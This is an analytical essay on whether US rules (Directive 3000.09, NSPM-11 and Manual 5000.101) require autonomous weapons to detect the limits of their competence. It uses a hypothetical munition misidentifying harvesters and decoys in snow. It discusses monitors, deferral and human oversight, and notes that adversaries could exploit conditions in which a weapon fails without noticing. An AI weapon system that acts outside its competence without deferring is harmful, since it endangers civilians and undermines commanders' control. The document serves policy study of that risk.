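# Must autonomous weapons recognize the limits of their competence? What the rules require and how it could be tested

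## Competence limits and how a weapon is approved

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further help from an operator. Every such weapon performs to the required standard only under some conditions, and the limit of those conditions is its competence boundary. Designers and testers can explore only part of that boundary before the weapon enters service. Competence-boundary awareness is a system's ability to recognize, while operating, that it has reached or crossed the boundary, so that a person can take over the decision or the weapon can break off. Without that ability, the weapon may carry on into an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

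US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its *Defense Primer* on the subject (2026) that news reports of a prohibition are mistaken, and that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons. Other countries have openly gone further. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator.

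### Snow, harvesters and decoys

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives. The commander has marked a box of ten by ten kilometers on a map, and the munition searches it for one type of armored vehicle. It uses a camera and a recognition model, a neural network that its developer trained on labeled pictures from deserts and from temperate farmland in summer. The approval papers list the munition's operating limits, the written conditions for its use: the marked box, forty minutes of flight, a minimum visibility, a working camera, and that one vehicle type. Nobody thought to include a condition about snow on the ground.

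On the day of the launch, snow covers everything. The box contains four of the vehicles that the commander wants destroyed, some combine harvesters whose unloading pipes stick out rather like gun barrels, and six decoys that the enemy built to look like the real vehicle.

Talk of a weapon that "knows its limits" can refer to any of four abilities here, and they need quite different machinery.

The simplest approach is to keep the munition inside written limits. Software checks its position, clock and camera status against a list of conditions and ends the mission when one is no longer met. The software doesn't need to understand the camera's images. However, the list covers only the conditions somebody wrote down, and over the snow the munition remains within its limits for the full forty minutes.

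To detect unfamiliar data, a system needs a monitor, a component that tracks the system's inputs, outputs or surroundings while it runs and can trigger an alert or a fallback. Here, the monitor would compare incoming pictures with the training pictures and raise an alert over the white fields. The alert would not indicate whether the model had identified a particular vehicle correctly.

Estimating the chance of being right means giving each identification a probability, such as 0.9. These probabilities are useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the identifications are actually correct. For example, about nine in ten of the identifications given a probability of 0.9 should be correct.

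The remaining ability is acting on that estimate. In deferral, the munition withholds its attack and passes the decision to an operator. If it may not proceed and no operator answers, it carries out a fallback such as loitering, breaking off or disarming. A munition can compute a good estimate and attack anyway, because its designers set the threshold for attacking too low or never connected the estimate to the logic that starts the dive.

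DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, distinguished two of these abilities in *CAML*, the description of its program on competency-aware machine learning. It wrote that learning systems could not communicate how complete their training was for a given task or, separately, how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. It wanted systems to have both abilities, partly to help with planning. A commander who learns before launch that a munition has had only summer training can send something else or give it less autonomy. The program has ended, and the description states its aims but does not report how well any system met them.

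A few cases from the example, some of them moved to a summer day or outside the box, show how the abilities come apart.

| What the camera sees | Within the written limits? | Similar to the training pictures? | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target vehicle on bare summer ground | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Good decoy on bare summer ground | Yes | Yes | Wrong: "target" |
| Target vehicle in snow, outline still clear | Yes | No | Right |
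| Harvester in snow, pipe pointing forward | Yes | No | Wrong: "target" |
| Target vehicle in summer, one kilometer outside the box | No | Yes | Right |

Even a flawless detector of unfamiliar data would miss the summer decoy, because the enemy made it to resemble the pictures on which the developer trained the model. A confidence score may mislead too. Suppose the model gives 0.95, and that this figure was accurate in trials without decoys. If the munition is equally likely to encounter any of the four real vehicles and six indistinguishable decoys, the chance that the object below is real is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The model cannot get that figure from the picture, since it depends on how many decoys the enemy has put out. The missing information has to come from another sensor, from intelligence reports or from a person.

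The opposite error occurs when the target vehicle is in snow. The munition identifies the vehicle correctly, but defers because the picture is unfamiliar. Because every picture in snow is unfamiliar, its coverage, the share of cases that it decides itself, would fall to zero, and a commander with a jammed radio link could not use it. That may still be the best outcome if the alternative is an attack on a harvester, but detecting unfamiliar data provides no way to weigh the lost coverage against the risk of a wrong attack.

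### What "unfamiliar" means

A recognition model's training distribution is the pattern of pictures and correct labels from which its training examples are drawn. Statisticians write it as p(x, y), the probability of meeting picture x together with label y. In the munition's training distribution, sand and green fields are common and white ground is almost absent. An out-of-distribution input is sensor data that differ in kind from the training data. No natural line marks where a difference becomes one of kind, so an engineer has to choose a threshold. A dusty summer evening, for example, may be rare in the training set without being out of distribution.

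Snow is a change of conditions. It changes the mix of pictures x but not the list of possible labels y. The vehicles on the ground are of the same types as before, so every picture still has a correct label that the model can give. The developer can work on this by collecting winter pictures.

A vehicle of a type the developer never photographed is a new kind of object, and adding winter pictures of known types does little to help a classifier handle it. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so even if the vehicle fits none of them, much of the probability may go to "target". Developers can add a label for "anything else", which helps to the extent that the training examples for that label resemble the new vehicle.

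"Out-of-distribution" describes data, though, and whether the data is familiar can differ from whether the object is. Pictures of the summer decoy look familiar even though the decoy is a new kind of object, and snow makes pictures of a familiar target unfamiliar. So the edge of the training distribution, the edge of the written limits and the competence boundary are three separate lines. A developer may hope that they lie close together but has no guarantee that they do.

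Competence-boundary awareness also differs from robustness, a term far more common in official documents. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House order on AI in defense and intelligence, defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. A more robust munition would still distinguish harvesters from armored vehicles in the snow. Robustness extends the competence boundary but does not give the munition a way to detect it, and a robustness requirement does not specify what should happen when the munition reaches it.

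Some autonomous weapons contain no model that learned from examples. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that, when the Pentagon last revised its policy, a defense official said some of these weapons will have no AI in them. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous by the US definition. A weapon with hand-written rules has no training distribution, but its competence still has limits, and any radar its designers failed to foresee may fall outside them.

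### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines the US categories by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The definitions here are from the 2023 text.

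A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track and rank those targets, time the shot and steer itself to them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) compared this category to today's precision-guided weapons. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself once activated. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon monitored by a person who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People outside the Pentagon often describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" for unsupervised ones.

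The invented munition counts as autonomous because of how the Department of Defense's glossary defines a specific target group. The definition includes "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The commander in the example named a vehicle type and a box on the map. If a reconnaissance drone had found the four vehicles first and an operator had selected that formation, the same munition could have flown as a semi-autonomous weapon.

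The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw in practice. Just Security described a swarm of drones launched against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether searching for each of them still falls under the operator's original selection. The distinction matters less for competence than it might seem, because finding a scattered tank under trees or in snow is the same recognition problem whether the operator or the weapon selected it.

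Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its technical capacity. Anduril, a US defense company, makes the Altius drones, which could plausibly carry out a whole attack themselves. In 2023 its chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, and Just Security described the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one. What a weapon is meant to do when its radio fails can decide its classification. If the invented munition waits for an operator's approval and breaks off the attack when the radio fails, it is arguably semi-autonomous. If it is meant to select and attack targets on its own when the radio fails, it has an autonomous mode, which is enough under the directive to exclude it from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

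### Three gates before fielding

Fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use, as opposed to trials and exercises. In the United States, the munition has to pass a legal review, test and evaluation, and, because of what it does, a senior review before it can be fielded. These processes overlap in time, and different people run them.

In the legal review, lawyers examine whether armed forces can use the new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined but conducts a review under its own rules. Under Department of Defense policy, the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must ensure that a legal review takes place whenever they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. If the weapon also needs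 a senior review, the department's General Counsel helps coordinate the legal review, and lawyers conduct a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

The military department or command that owns a program carries out its official test and evaluation, first through developmental tests while engineers are still changing the design, then through operational tests under realistic conditions. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for the operational tests, approves the test plans of major programs and judges whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards. Semi-autonomous weapons must also pass test and evaluation. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational test office's funds by two-thirds, according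 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Only some autonomous weapons face the senior review, and it comes on top of the other two. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, together with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. They must approve it again before fielding, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The Department of Defense exempts these weapons:

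- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging materiel, such as incoming missiles
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel

The munition over the snow fits none of them, because it selects its own targets, goes out to attack and carries a warhead. A later winter version would need a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms or intended environment differed enough to fall outside what the officials had approved.

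The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Department policy requires the review itself, and draft legislation that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would make it a legal requirement, the Arms Control Association reported.

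For weapons with AI, the senior officials also check consistency with the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete as of April 2026, and that in February the office in charge had filled three of the ten positions authorized for the work. The auditors were not examining weapon approvals, but their finding suggests that part of what reviewers check weapons against is unfinished.

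An autonomous weapon has no equivalent of a civil airliner's type certificate, in which an aviation authority confirms that the design meets published standards. Narrower certifications cover safety and operator training, but permission to field the munition comes from separate decisions by lawyers, testers and senior officials, all within the department that will use it. A "certification requirement" for competence-boundary awareness therefore means that a munition without this ability must fail one of these three reviews.

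## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

A US official who wanted to reject the munition because it cannot recognize snow as a problem would need a rule to cite. The obvious source is Directive 3000.09, which applies throughout the Pentagon and covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The 2023 text does not mention out-of-distribution data or a weapon's estimate of its own chance of success, but a few of its clauses come close enough to be worth reading word by word.

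### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations in 2016 described the vagueness as deliberate.

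The directive's requirement for human judgment is also weaker than a requirement for human control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not demand manual control. The commander in the example could exercise all of that judgment before launch, by choosing the box, the vehicle type and the hour.

One could still argue from this paragraph that a weapon should recognize the limits of its competence. The commander launched the munition assuming it could tell armored vehicles from harvesters. Snow makes that assumption less reliable, and a munition that reported the unfamiliar ground would give the commander a chance to reconsider.

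That is a good reason to want the ability, but the rest of the directive leaves it to people to know the weapon's limits. Before fielding, senior officials verify that operators and commanders have the training and doctrine to understand the "limitations of the system's autonomy". Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, must use each weapon consistently with its design and testing. A commander who knows that the tests covered only summer should therefore not launch the munition in January. The paragraph does not require the munition to detect the error if the commander launches it anyway.

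The directive also requires an interface that gives operators "transparent feedback on system status". Status ordinarily includes battery level, camera health and current mode. It might also include a confidence score, if a designer chose to display one. But the munition over the snow could accurately report that all its parts were working.

### Terminate or ask

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) is the strongest candidate for a requirement that weapons recognize the limits of their competence. It calls for weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The paragraph does not specify how the weapon should detect that it cannot comply.

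On a narrow reading, the constraints are limits stated in advance. The munition must detect when its forty minutes are up, when it has drifted out of the box, or when fog has cut visibility below the minimum. On a broad reading, it must also stop when it cannot carry out the commander's intentions for a reason nobody foresaw, which requires it to detect that reason. If the munition dives at a harvester inside the box, with time left and good visibility, it complies with the clause on the narrow reading but breaches it on the broad one.

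The text gives the broad reading some support. The duty to stop applies if the weapon cannot comply with the constraints, whatever the cause, and the constraints need only be "relevant", a looser word than "stated" or "approved". The glossary's definition of failure includes inability to perform as intended, and it lists decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(a) also requires weapons to function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Whoever writes the operating limits is unlikely to learn of an enemy's decoys in time to include them.

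If the phrase about intentions describes the whole engagement, the broad reading follows, because an attack on a harvester is plainly inconsistent with what the commander intended. In the Department of Defense's 2012 version, however, the phrase describes the timeframe. Weapons had to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2023 version adds area and other constraints after "timeframe", along with a comma, which makes the grammar less certain, but it more likely still means that the constraints must match the intentions.

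The instructions for the senior review support the same reading. Paragraph 4.1.c(2) repeats the clause for reviewers but changes "other relevant" constraints to "other applicable" parameters, and a parameter is usually a value that somebody sets. The next item on the reviewers' list separately covers whether the weapon's design and concept of employment together account for the risks to non-targets. A harvester is a non-target, so on the broad reading the two items would largely overlap. The department could also satisfy the non-target item partly through how commanders use the munition, for instance by keeping it away from farmland.

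Taken literally, the broad reading also requires something no weapon can do, since it covers even the good summer decoy. The directive does not require perfection. Under its definition of failure, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The narrow reading fits the directive's wording better. The broad reading holds only in a weaker form, in which the weapon must cope with unforeseen conditions well enough to keep unintended engagements at an acceptable level. The directive doesn't specify how to achieve this. A developer could add a monitor that recognizes unfamiliar ground or train the model on winter pictures until it worked in snow, or the department could confine the munition to summer.

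Even the narrow reading can require some perception. If the commander adds "no snow on the ground" to the constraints, a clock and a position sensor are no longer enough, and either the munition or a person must check for snow. But the commander has already foreseen snow, so the munition can check for that specific condition.

### The "governable" principle

The directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department promises to engineer AI capabilities with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also promises the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

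This is the only place where the directive requires the AI itself to be able to detect something. It must detect consequences, though, rather than conditions such as snow. A munition might detect a bus entering the blast area and break off its attack without any information about how well its recognition model works in winter. But to avoid mistakenly hitting a harvester, it would have to foresee its own error before the dive, which is close to estimating its chance of being right. The principle therefore supports the case for self-knowledge better than the terminate-or-ask clause does.

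An operator watching a video feed might still do the detecting that the principle calls for, and its second half, on deactivating systems, seems to describe something people do. The principle also applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover a weapon that runs on hand-written rules.

Another of the five principles, "reliable", favors written limits. It calls for AI with explicit, well-defined uses, and for testing of its safety and effectiveness "within those defined uses". A developer who defines the munition's use as farmland in summer could demonstrate its reliability without any test flights in winter.

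The directive sets no measure for either principle. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and AI Officer responsible for formulating "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them. Whether testers can fail a munition for poor detection depends on such requirements and on Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

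### What senior officials check, and when

In the senior review, officials check the terminate-or-ask requirement only once, before formal development. They verify that the munition is designed to complete engagements within its time, area and other parameters, and to terminate them or obtain operator input if it can't. In a major program, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering the weapon for production. In other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. At that stage the officials can examine a design, but there may be no finished munition, and perhaps no trained recognition model.

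The list for the second review, which takes place before fielding, does not repeat the clause. Officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior found during operations. The list also calls for a "monitoring regime" to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

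Elsewhere, the directive assigns monitoring to the military department that owns the weapon, in coordination with the Pentagon's test officials, to spot changes that call for more testing. This suggests that the mention of data inputs does not refer to a monitor aboard the munition that compares camera images with training pictures. Staff who study recordings from the first winter flights and order new trials would be doing what the directive describes. Their work could protect later missions but would not help a munition already circling over the snow.

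The clause remains in force between the two reviews. Testing, training and doctrine must still give the department sufficient confidence that the finished weapon will terminate the engagement or seek operator input. An official at the second review may demand evidence of this, but the checklist doesn't require anyone to do so.

A weapon that a company has already developed may not need the specific check. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that is to be "developed and then fielded by DoD", which suggests that a finished product needs only the second. That possibility matters more now that the White House has told national security agencies to adapt commercial AI from a range of suppliers.

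### Exemptions and waivers

The terminate-or-ask clause covers far more weapons than the senior review does. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt from senior review, but paragraph 1.2.a, the AI principles, the legal review and the test requirements in section 3 still apply to it. It must therefore terminate the engagement or obtain input when it cannot stay within its constraints. The department that owns the gun must check this through its ordinary approval process, and Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require the department to document why the exemption applies.

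The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion makes it unclear whether the directive covers software that helps people find and choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, the terminate-or-ask clause would apply to the software as well as to the drone or munition it directs.

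Any one of four senior officials can request a waiver for urgent military need. The waiver can lift section 4, which contains the reviewers' checklists, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires their approval, but not paragraph 1.2.a, the AI principles or the test requirements. A munition with a waiver would still have to terminate the engagement or ask an operator for input, but no senior official would have to verify that it does.

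The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exception, but the waiver does not cover paragraph 2.9.c, which separately requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews.

Congress must receive notice of each waiver within 30 days, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The same requirement applies to any directive that replaces this one.

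The public knows very little about how the senior review works in practice. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, there were no known reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no known direct Pentagon statement that it had not. Since fiscal 2025, the law has required annual reports to the defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the requirement runs through 2029. None of this gives the public a count of senior reviews or an example of officials applying the terminate-or-ask check to a real design.

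### From 2012 to 2023

The clause has changed since the Pentagon first wrote it.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave as required | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| What a weapon does if it cannot comply | Terminates, or "seeks" operator input before continuing | Terminates, or "obtains" operator input before continuing |
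| What minimizing failure means | No explanation | Acceptable levels of unintended engagement while still meeting mission objectives |
| Monitoring regime before fielding | No requirement | Required |

The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" weakens the requirement but makes it more realistic, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every condition it meets. The 2023 text makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not give figures for them. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same test results provide sufficient confidence, and the directive would not resolve their disagreement.

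The wider list of constraints makes the narrow reading more useful than it would have been in 2012, when a munition that only tracked time would have satisfied the clause. A commander can now rely on the clause for conditions such as visibility or the state of a sensor, as long as someone has anticipated them.

The 2023 directive also replaced "seek" with "obtain." Under the 2012 wording, a munition could arguably request operator input, receive no answer and continue the engagement. Under the 2023 wording, a munition that cannot comply with its constraints must receive input before continuing. If it cannot reach anyone, for example because its radio link is lost, it must terminate the engagement. On the narrow reading, though, this protection begins only once the munition has registered a breach of a stated limit, which the munition over the snow never does.

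Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for the policy, described the revisions at a January 2023 briefing as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. He said department rules had required it to reissue, update or cancel the directive after ten years. Garamone's official report also described the core of the directive as unchanged. That is fair for the overall structure of the reviews, but the new wording of the terminate-or-ask clause is stricter for any weapon that operates out of contact.

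Horowitz also told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Many of the directive's critics object to this. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, over concerns that include operational risk, accountability, and the law-of-war rules on distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch and other organizations have campaigned for a treaty. A better fallback clause gives supporters of a ban little reason to be reassured, because the weapon would still choose its own targets whenever it detected no problem.

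### The update ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive but did not prescribe new wording for any clause. The updated text must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, under which agencies should both eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

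The Pentagon could copy the memorandum's definitions of reliability and controllability into the directive without requiring a weapon to recognize the limits of its competence. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which a weapon could meet by working within its written limits. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which an operator at a screen or a team of analysts at base could do.

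The order worried some members of Congress. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would guard against the effects of a hurried update. He wrote that the 2023 directive has procedures to make weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation. He feared that shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trigger such incidents to get host countries to restrict or revoke US access to bases and airspace.

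An adversary with that aim would have good reason to look for conditions in which a weapon fails without detecting the failure. Gallego asked about friendly fire, foreign manipulation and harm to local civilians, but not about whether weapons can detect when they are outside the conditions they were tested in.

Horowitz, who had left government by then, was calmer. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the update expected and sensible given the pace of the technology, but said its value would depend on its contents, which were unknown. He told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, since those that don't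 waste missions and endanger their own troops. That interest is probably weaker when a mistake kills a farmer behind enemy lines and nobody reports it.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That does not match the 2023 text, which allows for weapons that choose their own targets. If the Pentagon wrote the official's version into the directive, the munition would need approval for each target. Avoiding a mistaken strike would then depend largely on whether the operator could recognize a harvester in the snow on a video feed.

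Public searches turned up no new version from the Pentagon as of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it could have issued one without releasing it. A fiscal 2024 law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so Congress may learn of a new text before the public does.

Other plans for autonomous weapons have moved ahead in the meantime. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. The memo calls for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns the directive.

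### What Congress might add

The laws Congress has passed so far on the directive deal with notices and reports, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 would set requirements for the weapons themselves. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include a means of intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

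These provisions would help an operator who already suspects that something is wrong. They offer little besides the monitoring data to an operator who suspects nothing, and data showing a working camera and a confident identification would not reveal the problem over the snow. The supervision requirement could have a larger effect. If lawyers read it as requiring a live link throughout the mission, the department could no longer send the munition into areas where the enemy jams its radio. The draft also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, according to NOTUS, does not explain what that judgment would look like.

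The committee would also establish a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Over time, testers could use these records to find the limits of a weapon's competence. But a munition that cannot detect when it has exceeded those limits will not report its own near misses, so people would have to find them in the recordings or on the ground.

According to the Arms Control Association, the House version directs the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but gives less detail and defers more to the department. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Public searches up to 6 December 2026 found no later vote or final law.

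## What US test rules require for unfamiliar conditions

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it leaves most of the detail to other documents. For operational tests, the main one is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike the directive, it mentions out-of-distribution data by name, so an official who wanted to fail the munition for not recognizing snow would look there next.

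The manual took effect in December 2024 and binds the military departments and their test organizations. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programs the director's office oversees. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from what is now called the Department of War, has entries as late as 10 July 2026 and shows no changes to the manual. The manual implements parts of Directive 3000.09, so the update that the White House ordered could still force a revision.

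### A hidden set of pictures

The manual divides a model's data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test dataset, so that nobody can tune the model to it. This dataset must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs and contain both familiar and out-of-distribution samples. For the munition, testers could include real or simulated images of snow-covered fields that the developer has never seen.

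According to the manual, the unfamiliar samples are for "demonstrating robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". A model can pass such a test by giving correct answers in unfamiliar conditions, such as snow, even if it cannot detect when its answers are unreliable.

Suppose testers show two versions of the munition the same 100 winter pictures of armored vehicles and harvesters. Version A, which the developer has retrained on more varied ground, acts on every answer it gives. Version B still has the summer model, but a monitor defers when it estimates the model is probably wrong. The figures are invented.

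| Result on 100 winter pictures | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, counting those it would defer | 90 | 70 |
| Pictures deferred to an operator | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong answers among the deferred pictures | 0 | 29 |
| Wrong answers it does not defer | 10 | 1 |

Version A scores 20 points higher on accuracy, which the manual lists with precision and recall among the metrics for a test strategy. Version B makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its coverage is only 40 percent. An official choosing between them needs to know about the deferrals as well as the accuracy. The manual doesn't require testers to record deferrals, but it allows them to add metrics for a particular system, so they could record every deferral while running the same pictures.

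The manual also treats "new examples" and "out-of-distribution samples" as the same thing, although a new photograph of a summer field is the same kind of picture the system was trained on. A tester could therefore meet the wording of the requirement without using any pictures of snow. Testers must also define what makes a test adequate, and the manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Those measurements would reveal the lack of snow, but the manual offers them only as examples.

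Robustness in the manual is better read as a measure of a model's performance than as a requirement that includes deferral. The manual's sentence concerns data for testing a model, and elsewhere the manual lists robustness beside accuracy as a performance measure. The word can also have a broader meaning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that some engineers use it for insensitivity to small changes in input, and others for acceptable performance in the worst case. From a mission perspective, the guidebook adds, a system is robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. A munition that broke off over the snow could meet that standard, so robustness in this sense could include deferral.

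### Who has to notice

The manual relies mostly on people to notice when a system goes beyond its limits. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including "when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

That is a sensible test for a munition with a good video link, since an operator can see snow. But the operator needs results from snow trials to predict what the munition will do there. If it flies normally until it dives at a harvester, the operator may have only seconds to recognize the mistake, and won't see it if the enemy has jammed the link.

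One requirement in the manual comes closer to having the machine itself recognize unfamiliar conditions. Test organizations must "support monitoring and governance" of fielded systems. The manual's examples include automated alert or disengage systems, and ways to revert to earlier versions or safer modes "if problematic performance occurs". But the requirement applies to testers and doesn't oblige developers to build an alert, and an alert that only reported a failing camera would fit the examples without detecting unfamiliar conditions.

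Test organizations must also "enable timely detection of data drift", meaning that incoming data has come to differ from the model's training data. Snow would count as drift. The manual does not specify where detection should happen or how quickly it must happen to be timely, so analysts studying recordings at base could satisfy this requirement, as they could the directive's monitoring regime.

A determined tester has two other provisions to work with:

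- The manual requires testers to characterize the results of negative tests, in which they feed a system invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it behaves. They could use snow pictures and record whether the munition attacked, deferred or broke off.
- Testers must evaluate the five AI principles, including the "governable" principle and its ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. For the specifics, the manual refers them to a separate toolkit.

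On either basis, a tester could report poor recognition as a weakness. The manual sets no pass mark for it, so whether the weakness should stop the munition is a matter of judgment. The rule for test plans is little help. Plans must account for surroundings that may push a system outside its expected parameters, but testers are to do this by prioritizing cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", which may reveal little about what happens outside it.

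### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions) and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature.

The manual covers the munition's recognition model because that model learned from labeled pictures. But a developer might use reinforcement learning to teach a later version its search pattern, or replace the recognition model with a general model that interprets both text and images. The manual excludes both kinds of component, but does not make clear whether using one would exclude the whole weapon or only that component.

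Unfamiliar conditions are especially hard to define for the excluded kinds of AI. With a supervised model, testers can compare snow pictures with a known set of training pictures. A commercial generative model may have been trained on a vast collection that its supplier won't disclose, so testers may not be able to tell which conditions are unfamiliar.

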